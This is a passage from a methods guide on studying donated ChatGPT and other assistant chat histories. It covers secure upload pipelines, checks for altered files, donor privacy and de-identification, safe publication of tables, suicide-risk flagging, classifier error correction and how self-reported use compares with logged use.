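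In a CANDOR study, each participant receives a personal upload link and chooses which platforms, types of data and periods to share. The file travels over an encrypted connection to a public server. The system replaces the file's original name with a research ID and copies the file to an internal server that nobody can reach directly from the internet. After confirming the transfer, it deletes the copy on the public server.

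This limits what an intruder could steal. If 500 people donate over ten weeks and each file spends an hour on the public server, someone who breaks in on a given afternoon will find at most a few files there, whereas with a single server they might find all 500. The second server doesn't protect against a researcher who misuses the data or an attacker who steals a researcher's login, so CANDOR also restricts each person to approved studies and logs security-related events.

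On the internal server, separate programs for each platform sort the data and remove identifying details. For Google searches, these include names, places, email addresses, web addresses and numbers. CANDOR also records what each participant chose to share, so researchers can distinguish a month that someone withheld from a month with no activity.

CANDOR's main drawback is that it doesn't process data in the browser, so the raw file leaves the participant's device before any of this happens. Port's users can inspect individual records before sending them, but CANDOR's currently cannot. The modules that Zhao and colleagues describe handle Google Search, TikTok and Spotify, so a team studying ChatGPT would have to write its own.

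Marta's team could combine the two approaches. Port could extract her messages and dates and let her check them. A pair of servers like CANDOR's could then receive and store what she sends. The team would have the text it needs to check its classifier, and her profile and uploaded files would stay on her laptop.

### Checking for missing or altered data

A file that opens correctly may still be incomplete. Researchers can run some checks as soon as it arrives, while the donor is still there to answer questions:

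- If the history is split into numbered files, are they all there?
- Do the first and last dates match when the donor says she started using the assistant and when she made the export?
- Are there long gaps, and does she remember a reason, such as a holiday, deleted chats or a second account?
- Do any conversation IDs also appear in another donor's file?

Matching IDs suggest that two people have submitted the same account, a particular risk when a study pays for each donation. The team also needs to ask participants about an empty file before recording that they didn't use the assistant, because a Gemini user who had turned off activity saving may have talked to it every day.

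In a panel study, researchers can compare a second export with the first to see which conversations have disappeared. Suppose Marta's spring export contains 210 conversations, and her autumn export contains 260 but only 195 of the original 210. The other 15 are missing, probably because she deleted them. The team still has their text from the spring, if her consent allows it to keep them. If she did delete them, the autumn file may also lack other chats that she started and deleted over the summer.

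Deliberate changes are harder to detect, because anyone can edit a JSON file in a text editor. Careless editing may leave a reply dated before its question, or a conversation dated before the model it used was released. ChatGPT's export also links each message to the one before it, so a deleted message can leave a broken link. Someone who edits carefully can avoid all of these signs. If a study needs more assurance, the team can watch a random sample of donors download and upload their files, in person or by video call, and check whether those files differ from the rest.

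Many donors who change a file are only protecting their privacy. If the upload page lets them remove messages and records how many they removed, they have less reason to edit the file themselves. When a file fails a check, the team should first ask for a fresh export, since a broken download is a more likely cause than fraud. The team should also decide which files to exclude before it looks at anyone's loneliness score, so that the results can't influence the choice.

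## Protecting donors and the people they write about

Once Marta uploads her messages, the research team holds two years of her private writing. OpenAI has the same text, but the team's copy is linked to her loneliness scores and perhaps her prescription records. The team has to keep that copy secure for years and decide in advance what to do if a message suggests that somebody is in danger.

### How chats can expose people

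People paste whole documents into ChatGPT, such as CVs, tenancy agreements and clients' emails with the signature still attached. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used a language model to sort 1.24 million messages from donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The model found personal information in 34.5% of them. Just under 2% of those, about 8,000 messages, contained account credentials, which a thief could use without knowing who the donor was.

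A reader can also recognise someone from details that reveal little on their own. Suppose Marta lives in a town of 40,000 people and mentions, in different months, that she is a nurse, that she works nights and that her husband moved out in April. The town may have 400 nurses, of whom 60 work nights and only one of those 60 has a husband who left that month. Even without these facts, a language model may guess her age, sex or personality from how she writes and what she asks about.

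Marta's husband never agreed to take part, but her chats may describe his drinking and quote his texts. Family life and relationships were the main subject of about 17,000 messages containing personal information in Zaman and Garimella's data. European law normally requires researchers to inform people whose data they get from someone else, but it makes an exception for research where this would take disproportionate effort, provided there are safeguards. Writing to Marta's husband would also reveal what she had written about him. The team can protect him better by not labelling his behaviour or quoting passages about him.

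A court might also order the university to hand over the chats, for example in a dispute over custody of Marta's children. The Dutch pilot's written promise to its students covered requests about fraud or plagiarism, but a university cannot promise to defy a judge. In the United States, researchers can obtain a Certificate of Confidentiality from the National Institutes of Health, which in most cases bars them from giving identifiable data to a court without the participant's consent. Elsewhere, the surest protection is to delete the chats before a court orders their release.

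### Removing names automatically

De-identification software usually combines two methods. Regular expressions, which are search patterns, find items with a predictable form, such as phone numbers and email addresses. Named entity recognition uses a trained model to find names of people, places and organisations in ordinary sentences. The program then replaces whatever it has found with a general label. Suppose Marta wrote:

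> My husband Tomas Weber moved out on 14 April. I'm the only night nurse on the children's ward at St Anna's in Steyr, so everyone knows about him and the choirmaster. Mouse says I should email him at t.weber@example.com. What do I write?

The program might turn this into:

> My husband PERSON moved out on DATE. I'm the only night nurse on the children's ward at ORGANISATION in PLACE, so everyone knows about him and the choirmaster. Mouse says I should email him at EMAIL. What do I write?

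Hospital staff would still recognise Marta, and choir members would recognise the choirmaster. The program mistook her sister's nickname, Mouse, for an ordinary word. Zhao and colleagues, who built the CANDOR donation system, warn that automated tools can miss nicknames, local references and combinations of details, so they restrict access to the text even after de-identification.

The four-country donations may still contain identifying details after automatic redaction. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied health information in these donations after software had replaced names, locations and phone numbers with labels. Their classifier still marked 632 conversations as containing direct clinical identifiers, such as patient numbers, and more than 3,000 as naming a particular hospital, clinic or doctor. Either the software had missed these names or the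 classifier was also counting the labels that had replaced them.

Software can also remove too much. A program that mistakes "Claude" for a person's name will delete the evidence that a donor uses a second assistant. If it replaces every name with PERSON, nobody can tell whether Marta is writing about one friend or six. Numbering the people would solve this but make her life easier to piece together. Accuracy also varies by language, so Zaman and Garimella ran their name-finding software only on English messages.

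A team can measure how many identifying details its removal software misses by asking two people to mark every such detail in a few hundred messages and comparing their marks with the software's output. If the software removes 97% of names, about 300 will remain in a collection that contains 10,000 names.

### What researchers have found in donated chats

Zaman and Hoque started with 202,590 conversations from the 1,252 people who donated their chat histories to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella. After removing donors with very short histories, they analysed 179,057 conversations from 1,057 people. They report that 21.3% of these conversations contained personal health information. Their counts are slightly inconsistent, and the breakdown by gender implies 21.1%.

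Because this study counted what people disclosed, the relevant check is whether people agree with the classifier's labels, rather than a comparison with chance. Two researchers reviewed 200 cases and judged 94% of the labels correct, but they drew the sample from the health categories, so it may not show how many disclosures the classifier missed. The classifier was also told to assume that a symptom was the user's own unless the user said otherwise. A father who asked about his daughter's rash without mentioning her would therefore count as disclosing his own health.

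The 21% also includes a lot of fairly harmless information. About two-thirds of the health disclosures received a low risk score, which covered diet, exercise and background details such as age. The researchers rated 3.6% of all conversations, or about 6,500, as high or extreme risk, mostly for naming a place of care or a stigmatised condition.

#### Guessing what donors did not say

Zaman and Garimella tested whether a model could infer personal details that donors had not stated. They removed messages in which donors declared their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then used Llama 3.3, which researchers can run on their own computers, to predict the age, gender and country of the same 1,057 people.

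The paper reports weighted F1 scores. An F1 score combines the share of the model's guesses for a group that are right with the share of the group's members it finds, and the weighting reflects the size of each group. The share of correct guesses, calculated here from the paper's results for each group, is easier to interpret.

| Trait | Model's correct guesses | Always guessing the largest group | Model's F1 | Baseline F1 |
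|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 76% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age, in four brackets | 52% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The model did much better than the baseline on country, but only 10 percentage points better on gender and 12 on age. The country result needs caution because many Brazilians can be identified by their use of Portuguese, and the filter for personal statements did not target nationality or place of residence. According to the paper's introduction, software removed place names, but according to its methods section, that software was used only to count disclosures.

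The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they asked technical questions, and placed none of the 59 donors aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Researchers should not use a model's guesses to fill in missing ages or genders, because the errors would fall mainly on particular groups, such as women who write code.

Zaman and Garimella also tested automated guesses about the religion, income and voting of 212 Indian donors. They had asked these donors about caste, but left it out of the tests because guessing it automatically could help to legitimise caste profiling. Other teams can also rule out some inferences before they start.

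#### Guessing personality

For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) at ETH Zurich collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users. They trained models to sort people into three groups on each personality trait and compared the results with a standard questionnaire. Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the models were up to 61% accurate, did best on agreeableness and emotional stability, and made better predictions from longer histories.

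Random guessing would be right 33% of the time if the three groups were the same size, but if half the participants were in the middle group, always guessing "middle" would be right 50% of the time, and 61% would be much less impressive. The 61% is also the best result, not the average. Cögendez and colleagues report accuracy better than random "in multiple cases", which suggests that in other cases it was no better than random.

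Their clearest comparison with a baseline is for extraversion. In chats about relationships and personal reflection, accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms. If the baseline were 33%, that would mean 48% accuracy. A prediction this uncertain is weak evidence about Marta. The researchers consider the risk to individuals small, according to Desmarais, but worry that someone could use such predictions to target propaganda at large numbers of people.

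#### Notes that ChatGPT keeps about its users

Some exports also contain ChatGPT's "memories", short notes it saves about a user for later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 2,050 such notes in the histories of 80 donors from InVivoGPT. The researchers detected a request to save something in only 4% of cases, but they searched for words such as "remember" and would have missed less obvious requests.

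GPT-4o classified 28% of the notes as containing personal data and 52% as containing psychological information, such as a wish or a fear. The first figure is approximate, because the model agreed with the researchers' own labels only 74% of the time. One note recorded that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family. Someone can learn from a single note like this what they would otherwise have to read dozens of chats to find out.

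Karnam and colleagues chose not to collect the profile file from these donors, but some of the notes contained names anyway. A program that keeps only the donor's own messages would remove the notes. Zaman and Hoque believe current exports no longer include them, but files donated earlier still do.

### Safeguards and what they cost

No single safeguard covers every risk. Some protect the stored chats, while others protect people from being recognised in published results.

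| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it costs the research |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only labels | People reading the chats later | Nobody can correct or add labels |
| Secure analysis room | Copying and theft | Slower work with fewer tools |
| Minimum group size | Recognition in a published table | Rare groups disappear |
| Differential privacy | Recognition by comparing tables | Less precise figures |
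| Deletion date | Later leaks, misuse and court orders | No reanalysis afterwards |

If the team keeps only labels for the chats, not the text, a thief can't read what a donor wrote about her husband. But labels can still be sensitive, since a file might show that donor 212 asked about self-harm on 3 May. The team can reduce this risk by keeping only monthly totals for each label, but then it couldn't study what happened in the days around an event.

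A secure analysis room is usually a computer that approved researchers log in to remotely. They can analyse the chats but cannot download them, and staff check every table before releasing it. Zaman and Garimella recommend this kind of controlled access, together with agreements that forbid researchers to identify or profile donors. It is the best option when researchers need the text, but it can't stop an approved analyst from recognising someone she knows.

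#### Publishing tables safely

A minimum group size stops a team from publishing figures about very few people. Zaman and Hoque's tables include a row for donors aged 65 or over, but there was only one such donor. The row shows that this person had five conversations, four of which contained health information. Zaman and Garimella, who studied the same donors, combined everyone aged 45 or over. Doing the same in Zaman and Hoque's tables would have produced a group of 59 but hidden any differences between people of 50 and 70.

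Readers can sometimes get around a minimum group size by comparing tables. Suppose one table shows that 5 of the 12 donors in a town are being treated for depression, and another shows that 4 of the 11 who don't work nights are. Both groups meet a minimum of ten, but together the tables reveal that the one donor who works nights is in treatment.

Differential privacy addresses this problem by adding random noise to published figures. It guarantees that including or excluding any one donor changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. The team chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. To publish a count of donors, the team can draw noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the factor is about 1.65, and a true count of 30 would appear as a number between 24 and 36 95% of the time.

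Counts of messages need much more noise than counts of people, because one donor may have sent thousands. If the team counts at most 100 messages from each person, the noise becomes 100 times larger, and the published total could easily be off by 600. That may be acceptable for a total of 20,000, but it would make a total of 800 useless. Each additional table also weakens the protection, because the values of ε add together. The method suits a few large tables better than dozens of small ones, and it doesn't protect the chats on the server.

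#### Deleting the chats

Karnam et al. and Dash et al. both promise to delete their data within three years of finishing their projects. Extending a project would postpone deletion, so a team should also set a final calendar date for it. The team must also delete backups and any copies held by an outside company. It may be able to keep monthly totals for longer if the donors agreed to this.

### Sending chats to a commercial model

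Researchers need a classifier for large collections, and the easiest one to use often belongs to a company. Karnam's team and Dash and colleagues both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, yet Dash and colleagues state that they shared the donated data with no third party. Presumably they did not count OpenAI because it already had the conversations, but a donor might read the promise differently.

That reasoning fails if a donor has deleted a chat from her account since exporting it. Suppose Marta exports her history in March, then deletes her messages about the separation in April. If the team sends those messages to OpenAI for classification in June, the team gives the company back text that she wanted it to remove.

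Researchers can avoid sending chats to any company by running a model on their own computers. Zaman and Hoque did this because the chats were sensitive, but their computing cluster could not run anything larger than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. That model could not classify text in some Nigerian languages, such as Hausa. A team should test a local model and a commercial one on the same few hundred hand-labelled messages, using text that it wrote itself or that donors have cleared for this purpose. If the local model is nearly as accurate, there is little reason to send everyone's chats to a company.

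If the commercial model is the only one good enough, the team should remove names from the messages before sending them and label each message with a random number instead of the donor's study code. It should never send survey answers or health records with the messages. The contract should specify how long the company may keep the messages, who can read them and in which country it stores them.

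### Why linkage raises the risk

Zhao and colleagues note that linking chats to surveys or clinical records makes them more useful but also makes donors easier to identify. The survey adds facts Marta may never have typed in a chat. If the team records birth year (60 possibilities), sex (2) and region (9), there are 1,080 possible combinations. With 500 donors spread evenly among them, about 63% would be the only donor with their combination. A colleague who knows Marta took part could use those three facts to find her row.

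Linkage also increases what someone could learn after identifying a donor. Besides her chats, they might see her loneliness scores and a prescription for antidepressants. The panel company and the hospital pose a particular risk because they already know who she is and hold part of her record, so either could recognise her by matching a few dates.

The team can replace birth years with age bands and exact dates with weeks, unless the analysis needs the exact values. It can also divide the work so that the people who check the classifier see messages but no survey answers or health records, and the people who estimate effects see the answers, records and classifier's labels but no messages. Only one or two people, who do neither job, hold the key that connects study codes to names.

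### When a message reveals danger

Any large collection of chats is likely to include some about suicide, violence or abuse. Researchers who find one may have a legal duty to act, depending on the country and their profession. In some American states, anyone who suspects child abuse must report it. The team should clarify these duties with its ethics board and a lawyer before the first upload, and tell donors under what circumstances it would break confidentiality.

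Most of the messages will be old. A donor who wrote about wanting to die 18 months ago and answered a survey last week is unlikely to need emergency help now, but one who wrote about it a few days ago might. The team could therefore run a classifier for suicide risk on each new donor's last 30 days of messages as soon as they arrive. If it first looks at the chats six months later, it may discover an emergency too late to help.

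A classifier will raise many false alarms because real emergencies are rare. Suppose 500 donors have sent 200,000 messages, and 40 of those messages express an intention to self-harm. A classifier that finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce 36 real warnings and about 200 false ones. Some false alarms will come from fiction or homework. Zaman and Garimella found first-person statements that were part of riddles. A trained clinician could read all 236 messages in a day or two, and should do so before anyone contacts a donor.

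If the clinician thinks the danger is current, the person who holds the key can give her the donor's phone number. She would normally speak to the donor before contacting anyone else, unless a delay would put someone at risk or the law requires a report. A team that collects chats anonymously or receives only monthly totals can't contact donors this way. If such a team uses a program on the donor's own device, the program can still show everyone a crisis number, and make it more prominent when it finds a worrying message, without telling the researchers who saw it.

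### Letting others check the study

Other researchers can examine much of a study without seeing any chats. Karnam and colleagues published their code, and Dash and colleagues also released the instructions they gave their classifier. Zhao and colleagues recommend sharing the programs that read and de-identify the exports, along with the settings used in each study. Outsiders can then check for errors and run the same procedure on new donors.

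Published code can't show whether the original team labelled its messages correctly. To have the labels checked, the team can invite an independent researcher into the secure analysis room to label a random sample by hand and rerun the main analysis. A researcher who can't visit could write a program and test it on made-up data in the same format. The original team would then run it on the real chats and return only the tables. Either check takes more work than reading the published code, so the team needs to budget for it.

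Readers also want to see examples of the messages behind each category. Zaman and Hoque used a model to replace identifying details in real chats with realistic false ones, keeping the original wording and tone. A friend might still recognise the way someone writes, so it is safer to write new examples and label them as invented. Any outside check should take place before the team deletes the original chats.

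## Turning messages into measures of use

Marta's de-identified file holds 400 messages, each with a date and time. To relate her use of ChatGPT to her loneliness, the team has to reduce the messages to one number for each period, such as messages per day or the share that ask for advice. Two sensible measures can rank the same donors differently.

### Choosing what to count

| Measure | How to calculate it for Marta | What can distort it |
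|---|---|---|
| Messages | Count the prompts she sent | "Thanks" counts as much as a page about her marriage |
| Active days | Count the dates with at least one prompt | Times in another time zone put some late-night prompts on the wrong date |
| Sessions | Group prompts that are close together in time | The length of the gap that starts a new session |
| Minutes | Add up the lengths of her sessions | The same gap, plus reading time and breaks |
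| Topics | Label each prompt, for example as health or work | Wrong labels |
| Kind of reliance | Label what she asks for, for example facts or a decision | Prompts that fit more than one label |
| Model used | Calculate each model's share of the replies | Automatic switching between models |

The first four measures need only dates and times, so participants can calculate them without showing anyone their text, as those in *GPTFootprint* did with their query counts. A person or a program has to read the messages to measure topics and reliance.

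Even a simple count of messages needs a rule for which ones to include. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), another study of donated exports, distinguishes three kinds of sender: the user, the assistant and the tools the assistant uses. Only the user's messages show what she did. Counting every message would at least double Marta's total, and more than double it if ChatGPT often searched the web for her. Karnam and colleagues avoid this by counting turns, each made up of a prompt and its reply.

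The team also has to choose between counts and shares. If Marta starts using ChatGPT for her shift reports and sends 400 more messages, her 40 requests for advice fall from 10% of her messages to 5%, although she seeks as much advice as before. A count is better for studying how much advice she gets, and a share is better for studying what she mainly uses ChatGPT for.

A percentage also depends on its denominator. Karnam and colleagues found that donors followed a suggestion from ChatGPT in 18.3% of turns and did not follow one in 24.6%. ChatGPT made no suggestion in the remaining turns, so donors followed about 43% of the suggestions they received. If a new model made twice as many suggestions and donors still followed 43% of them, the 18.3% would double even though donors were no more likely to follow any given suggestion.

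### Estimating time from timestamps

An export records when Marta sent a message, but not when she stopped reading the reply. To estimate her time on ChatGPT, the team groups her messages into sessions and starts a new session whenever the gap between two messages exceeds some limit. On one day, for example, she might send messages at 07:50, 07:56, 08:34, 19:10, 19:15, 19:40, 20:25 and 20:31.

| | 30-minute limit | 60-minute limit |
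|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 4 | 2 |
| Length of each, in minutes | 6, 0, 30 and 6 | 44 and 81 |
| Total | 42 minutes | 125 minutes |

The longer limit triples her estimated time. The whole difference comes from two gaps between messages, of 38 and 45 minutes, which she may have spent reading a long reply or putting the children to bed. Under the shorter limit, her message at 08:34 counts as a session of zero minutes. The team could add two minutes after the last message of each session, which would bring the totals to 50 and 129 minutes.

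Session counts may be less sensitive to the limit. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) counted ChatGPT sessions in records of American households' desktop browsing. They found 409,133 sessions with a one-hour limit, 4.9% more with a 30-minute limit and 4.4% fewer with a two-hour limit. They worked from page loads rather than messages, and they always counted different conversations as separate sessions, so their total could never fall below the 263,008 conversations in the data. If Marta had typed her 19:15 message in a new chat, they would have counted one more session for her that day.

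Minutes of use depend on too many guesses to be the main measure when a count of messages or active days would do. A team that needs minutes should repeat its analysis with at least two limits.

### How long were the undergraduates' sessions?

The 36 American undergraduates in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* donated 1,631 chats containing 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. They had an average of 45 sessions each, averaging 13.2 minutes, which suggests about ten hours of use per student. But the standard deviation of the number of sessions was 66, larger than the mean, so a few heavy users probably pulled the average up. Researchers often analyse the logarithms of such uneven counts, which treat a rise from 10 sessions to 20 the same as one from 100 to 200.

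The paper's account of its data and methods does not explain how the researchers calculated the durations. A session seems to be a single chat, because 1,631 chats divided among 36 students is 45 each. If the researchers timed each chat in the obvious way, from its first message to its last, the students can hardly ever have gone back to an old chat, because reopening just one in 100 a day later would have added 14 minutes to the mean. Alternatively, the researchers may have left out long gaps. *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, which analyses the same students' chats, also reports the 13.2 minutes.

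In Karnam and colleagues' collection, the average conversation had only six turns but lasted 16.6 hours, with a standard deviation of 198.7 hours. Most of that time was presumably breaks, some of them lasting weeks. Comparing this average directly with the students' would suggest that these donors spent 75 times as long on each chat.

The students' histories also show how hard it is to measure when someone stops using ChatGPT. The researchers wanted to know which kinds of use predicted that a student would stop, and they treated the last donated message as the stopping date. They acknowledge that a student who donated in January and kept using ChatGPT in February would be counted as having stopped. The usual solution is to treat anyone who was active shortly before the export as still using the assistant, with an unknown stopping date. The analysis also fitted 23 predictors to data from only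 36 students. Some of its results imply that a type of use cut the rate of stopping by 99%, which is more likely an artifact of overfitting than a real effect.

### What a chat history leaves out

The same researchers counted a week without messages as a week without use, on the grounds that an export is a complete history. But Marta's may lack or misrepresent:

- chats she deleted, and temporary chats, which ChatGPT does not keep in her history
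- her use of Claude, Gemini or a second ChatGPT account
- chats in an account that her employer manages
- who was typing, if her children use her account for homework
- her tone of voice in spoken conversations, which a transcript does not preserve
- her use of assistants built into other software, such as a word processor or messaging app
- work that an agent did for her, since one instruction can set off dozens of steps, some of them outside the chat
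- what she did with an answer, such as whether she ever sent the email that ChatGPT drafted.

If everyone's history lacked the same share of their use, the team could still tell heavy users from light ones. But the people who rely on assistants most may also be the most likely to use several, and then their histories would leave out the most use. Deleted chats are probably more private than the ones people keep, so deletion affects a measure of emotional support more than a measure of homework help.

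A few survey questions can reveal some of these gaps. The team can ask which assistants Marta uses, whether anyone shares her account, how often she deletes chats and whether she follows the advice she gets. It can then repeat its analysis using only donors who say nearly all their use is in the donated account. For agents, the team should count the user's instructions separately from the steps the agent takes to carry them out, or someone who delegated a single task will look like a heavy user.

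### Writing a codebook and checking the labels

To measure topics or reliance, researchers first write a codebook that defines each category and gives rules for doubtful cases. For the study of undergraduates, two researchers read 1,882 messages and developed 42 subcategories in five broad groups. They discussed every disagreement and changed the definitions where necessary. For example, when a student asked ChatGPT to put a mathematical statement into symbols, one researcher classified the request as a logic task and the other as translation. They settled on translation and added a rule that mathematical content alone does not make a request technical. They stopped revising once a whole batch of chats required no changes, then had GPT-4o use the codebook to label the rest.

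Each message could have only one label. If a student wrote that she was miserable and asked for help with an essay, the message counted only as a request for help with an essay. The researchers note that their counts therefore understate emotional content, so this codebook would be a poor choice for a study of loneliness. Phang and colleagues instead used 25 classifiers, each with its own question to be answered yes, no or unsure, so one message could show several signs of emotional involvement. To save computation, they ran the narrower classifiers only on conversations that a broad one had flagged, so the narrower ones also missed anything the broad ones did.

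A label can also be accurate without measuring what the researchers care about. The strongest predictor of how many messages a student sent in a given week was how often ChatGPT had apologised the week before. The researchers interpret this as evidence that students value having mistakes corrected. But in one 91-turn conversation, ChatGPT apologised in 15 turns without producing a working solution, and the measure counted those apologies the same as ones that came with a correction.

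#### Agreement between labellers

Before trusting a classifier, the team needs a sample that people have labelled by hand. Two people should label it independently, because if they cannot agree on what counts as personal advice, no program can be said to get it right. Simple agreement is a generous measure, since two people who both answer "no" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

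kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label 200 messages. Both call 20 of them advice and 160 not advice, and they disagree on the other 20, with each person calling ten of those advice. They agree on 90% of the messages. Each labels 15% of the messages as advice, so they would agree on 0.15² + 0.85² = 74.5% by chance. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ 0.255 = 0.61, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

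The study of undergraduates compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones on 100 messages from each of five broad categories, and agreement was good (kappa from 0.75 to 0.91). But these results apply to the broad categories, while the analysis of students' later use relied on the 42 subcategories. The two human labelers settled their differences by discussion, so the researchers report no kappa between them, and readers cannot tell how clear-cut the categories were.

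#### Two ways to be wrong

Sensitivity is the share of actual requests for advice that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of other messages that it leaves unflagged. Together they show whether the classifier tends to miss requests or to flag messages that contain none, which kappa does not show.

A correct total does not guarantee either. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested language models on tweets that people had already labelled, 43.0% of them as hate speech. One model, Zephyr, also flagged 43.0%, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. The two errors cancelled out in this collection, but with the same error rates Zephyr would flag 28% of a collection in which only 10% of tweets were hateful. A classifier like this could give the right average for a group of donors and still be of little use for identifying which of them seek the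 most advice.

Errors can also build up when researchers combine messages. In one version of their method, Phang and colleagues counted a conversation as positive if the classifier flagged any message in it. They noted that this produces more false positives in long conversations, and ran a further analysis to adjust for it. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will wrongly flag about 5% of conversations with five messages and 39% of those with 50. Someone who has long conversations about spreadsheets could therefore be wrongly counted as emotionally involved with the chatbot.

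### When a category is rare

When a category is rare, as in the search for donors at risk of suicide, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. If 100 of 10,000 messages, or 1%, mention self-harm, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would find 90 of them. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 9,900, or 99 messages. It would therefore flag 189 messages, or 1.9% of the collection, and more than half of those flags would be wrong.

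If the team knows the error rates, it can work backwards from the flagged share to the true one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for language models:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.0189 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0089 ÷ 0.89 = 0.01, or 1%.

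The correction can be large. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to look for signs of vulnerability in 2,977 British police logs. The model labelled 12.8% of the logs as containing evidence of substance misuse. After people reviewed a sample of its labels, the corrected estimate was 5.0%, with a 95% interval from 3.7% to 6.5%.

However, the formula needs precise error rates. Suppose the team checks 2,000 messages that do not mention self-harm and finds that the classifier wrongly flagged 20. The true rate of false alarms could plausibly be from 0.6% to 1.5%, which puts the corrected share between about 1.4% and 0.4%. *AuAu* (2026), a study of authoritarian attitudes in language models' answers, makes the same correction. It includes this uncertainty in its intervals by repeatedly redrawing the hand-labelled sample at random and recalculating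 the error rates each time.

Measuring sensitivity is harder still, because 1,000 messages chosen at random would contain only about ten true cases. The team can have people read a larger proportion of the flagged messages than of the unflagged ones, as long as it weights the results to reflect this. It also has to have them read some unflagged messages, because any cases the classifier missed are among those.

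The correction fixes an average but does not show which flags are false. It also fails if the error rates in the hand-labelled sample differ from those in the messages under study, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) warns. A team that compares chats before and after a model update, or in German and English, therefore needs a labelled sample from each group. Phang and colleagues found that most of their classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as typed ones, which they attributed to differences in how people use the two. That is plausible, but their check on a small set of internal examples does not establish whether the classifiers were equally accurate on transcripts of speech.

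### What measurement error does to an estimated effect

Random errors in each donor's figure make the link between use and loneliness look weaker than it is. Statisticians call this attenuation. For a single exposure:

estimated slope = true slope × variance of the true exposure ÷ (variance of the true exposure + variance of the error)

If the true share of advice requests varies between donors with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 6, then true differences account for 64 ÷ (64 + 36) = 0.64 of the variance in the measured share. If loneliness really rises by 0.020 for each extra percentage point, the study will find a rise of about 0.013.

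Measurement error shrinks the slope more when the team compares each donor with herself, because people usually change less over a few months than they differ from one another. Suppose true changes between two surveys have a standard deviation of 4 points, and so a variance of 16. Each survey period has its own error, so the error in the change has a variance of 36 + 36 = 72. The fraction of the variance that comes from true change drops to 16 ÷ (16 + 72) = 0.18, and the slope drops to about 0.004. A panel study can therefore find almost no effect even when there is a real one.

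A team that can estimate the fraction can divide the slope by it. This widens the interval in the same proportion, so a result that was not significant stays that way. Measuring each donor more accurately is better. For example, using three months of her messages instead of two weeks lets more of the random errors cancel out.

The formula applies only if the errors are unrelated to the true exposure and to the outcome. If a classifier finds exactly half of everyone's requests for advice, its errors depend on the true exposure, because it misses more requests from people who make more. A true difference of 2 points between donors is then measured as 1 point, and the estimated slope per point doubles.

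Classification errors related to the outcome can push the estimate in either direction. Suppose lonely donors and other donors both seek advice in 10% of their messages, and the classifier finds 90% of those requests in each group. It also wrongly flags 4% of the lonely donors' remaining messages, because they write about everyday matters in a sadder tone, but only 1% of the other donors'. The measured shares are 12.6% for lonely donors and 9.9% for the rest, so advice-seeking appears to be associated with loneliness when it is not.

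Now suppose lonely donors do seek advice more often, in 14% of their messages, but ask so indirectly that the classifier detects only 60% of their requests. If it also wrongly flags 1% of messages that don't seek advice in both groups, the measured share is 9.3% for lonely donors and 9.9% for the others, reversing the true association.

To check for this, the team should calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for lonelier and less lonely donors, using labels from people who have not seen the loneliness scores. Hand-labelling cannot show whether lonelier donors also delete more of their requests for advice before exporting their chats, so the team has to rely on what donors say about deleting chats or compare two exports from the same account.

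## How self-reported use compares with logged use

Marta told researchers that she "hardly ever" asks ChatGPT for advice, but her chat history contains 40 requests for it. She may have forgotten them, or she may not count a question about her sister as asking for advice. Surveys ask people how much they use an assistant, what for, and how their use has changed. People can be right about one of these and wrong about the others, so researchers need to check each answer separately.

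### Earlier evidence from phones and social media

Researchers compared self-reports with logs of phone and social media use long before ChatGPT. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, combined 66 such comparisons from 44 studies, most of them about phones. The average correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38 (95% interval 0.33 to 0.42), where 1 would mean perfect agreement about who uses more. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 42% of the heaviest quarter of users by logs would also be in the heaviest quarter by their own account, compared with 25% by chance.

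The correlation between self-reported and logged use varied widely across studies, so the average of 0.38 is a poor guide to how well any particular questionnaire works. None of the features that Parry and colleagues tested explained the variation. The average correlation was similar for phones and social media, and whether people reported time spent or how often they did something.

A correlation between reported and logged use doesn't show whether the reported amounts are right. In 49 comparisons of averages, the reported average was within 5% of the logged one only three times. It was too high in 23 comparisons and too low in 23, so researchers cannot correct self-reports by adding or subtracting a standard amount. The direction of the error may depend on the question. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (Yang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier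 research in which Facebook users overestimated their time on the site but underestimated their number of visits.

Parry and colleagues explain that people find it hardest to recall things they do often and alongside other activities. Asking ChatGPT a quick question while cooking could be one example. But writing a prompt takes more deliberate effort than glancing at a phone, so people may remember it better. The older studies give good reason to doubt self-reports of assistant use, but they can't show how large the errors are.

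### How much people use an assistant

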